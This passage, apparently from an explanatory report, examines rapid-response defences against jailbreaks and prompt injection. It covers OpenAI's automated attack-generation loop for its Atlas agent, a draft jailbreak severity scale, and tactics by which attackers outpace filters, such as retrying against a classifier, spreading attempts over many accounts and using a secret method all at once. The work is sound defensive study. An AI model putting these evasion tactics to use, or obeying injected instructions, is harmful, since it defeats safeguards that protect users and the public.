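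Developers can also attack their own systems. OpenAI does this to protect the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas from prompt injection. The agent reads web pages and acts for the user. In prompt injection, a problem related to jailbreaks, an attacker puts instructions into material the agent reads. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the company's method, which it calls a rapid response loop. OpenAI trained a language model to invent attacks. The model tries each one in a simulator, sees how the agent would respond and revises it. When it finds a new kind of successful attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and improves other safeguards.

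By December 2025, this process had found attack methods that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports, and OpenAI had released an updated agent to all Atlas users. The first example of each attack used computing time but caused no harm, as in Christiano's rehearsals for catastrophes. OpenAI still expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. It has not published how long it takes to update the agent after discovering an attack, or how often outsiders find an attack before its own model does.

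Anthropic's plans for Fable 5 are more specific about when to act. Its draft scale, published in July 2026, rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it requires and how easily others can obtain it. Anthropic says it will begin preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class, such as one that someone is using to devastate a power grid. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

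These commitments set no deadline for confirming a jailbreak's severity or completing a fix. The draft also allows a higher rating for jailbreaks that exploit a fundamental capability and would take a long time to block. Retraining a classifier on 1,000 variants might be quick, but it would not stop a jailbreak that no available classifier can detect.

### When one answer is enough

Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response may be inadequate if a single harmful answer can cause substantial damage. How much damage one answer can do depends on what the attacker wants, even when the jailbreak is the same. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon may need correct answers to dozens of questions over several weeks, which gives the developer time to notice, but an attacker who already has access to a company's network may need only one working piece of attack code.

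An attacker who can keep trying has some chance of getting past even a good filter. At a success rate of 1.3%, he would need about 77 attempts on average to get one answer, if the attempts were independent. Most of the failed attempts would trigger the classifier, so a developer that watches for repeated alarms could suspend his account before he succeeded. An attacker who spreads his attempts over many accounts is harder to notice.

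Rapid response also works better if harmless or minor uses of a jailbreak come first. Peng and colleagues point out that many people may try a new method on something trivial, such as getting a chatbot to repeat a swear word, before anyone uses it for a serious crime. A developer that detects these early uses can block the method in time. It gets no warning from an attacker who discovers a method alone, keeps it secret and asks all his questions in one afternoon. If the developer retrains its classifier that evening, it can stop the next person who uses the method, but not the first attacker, who already has his answers.
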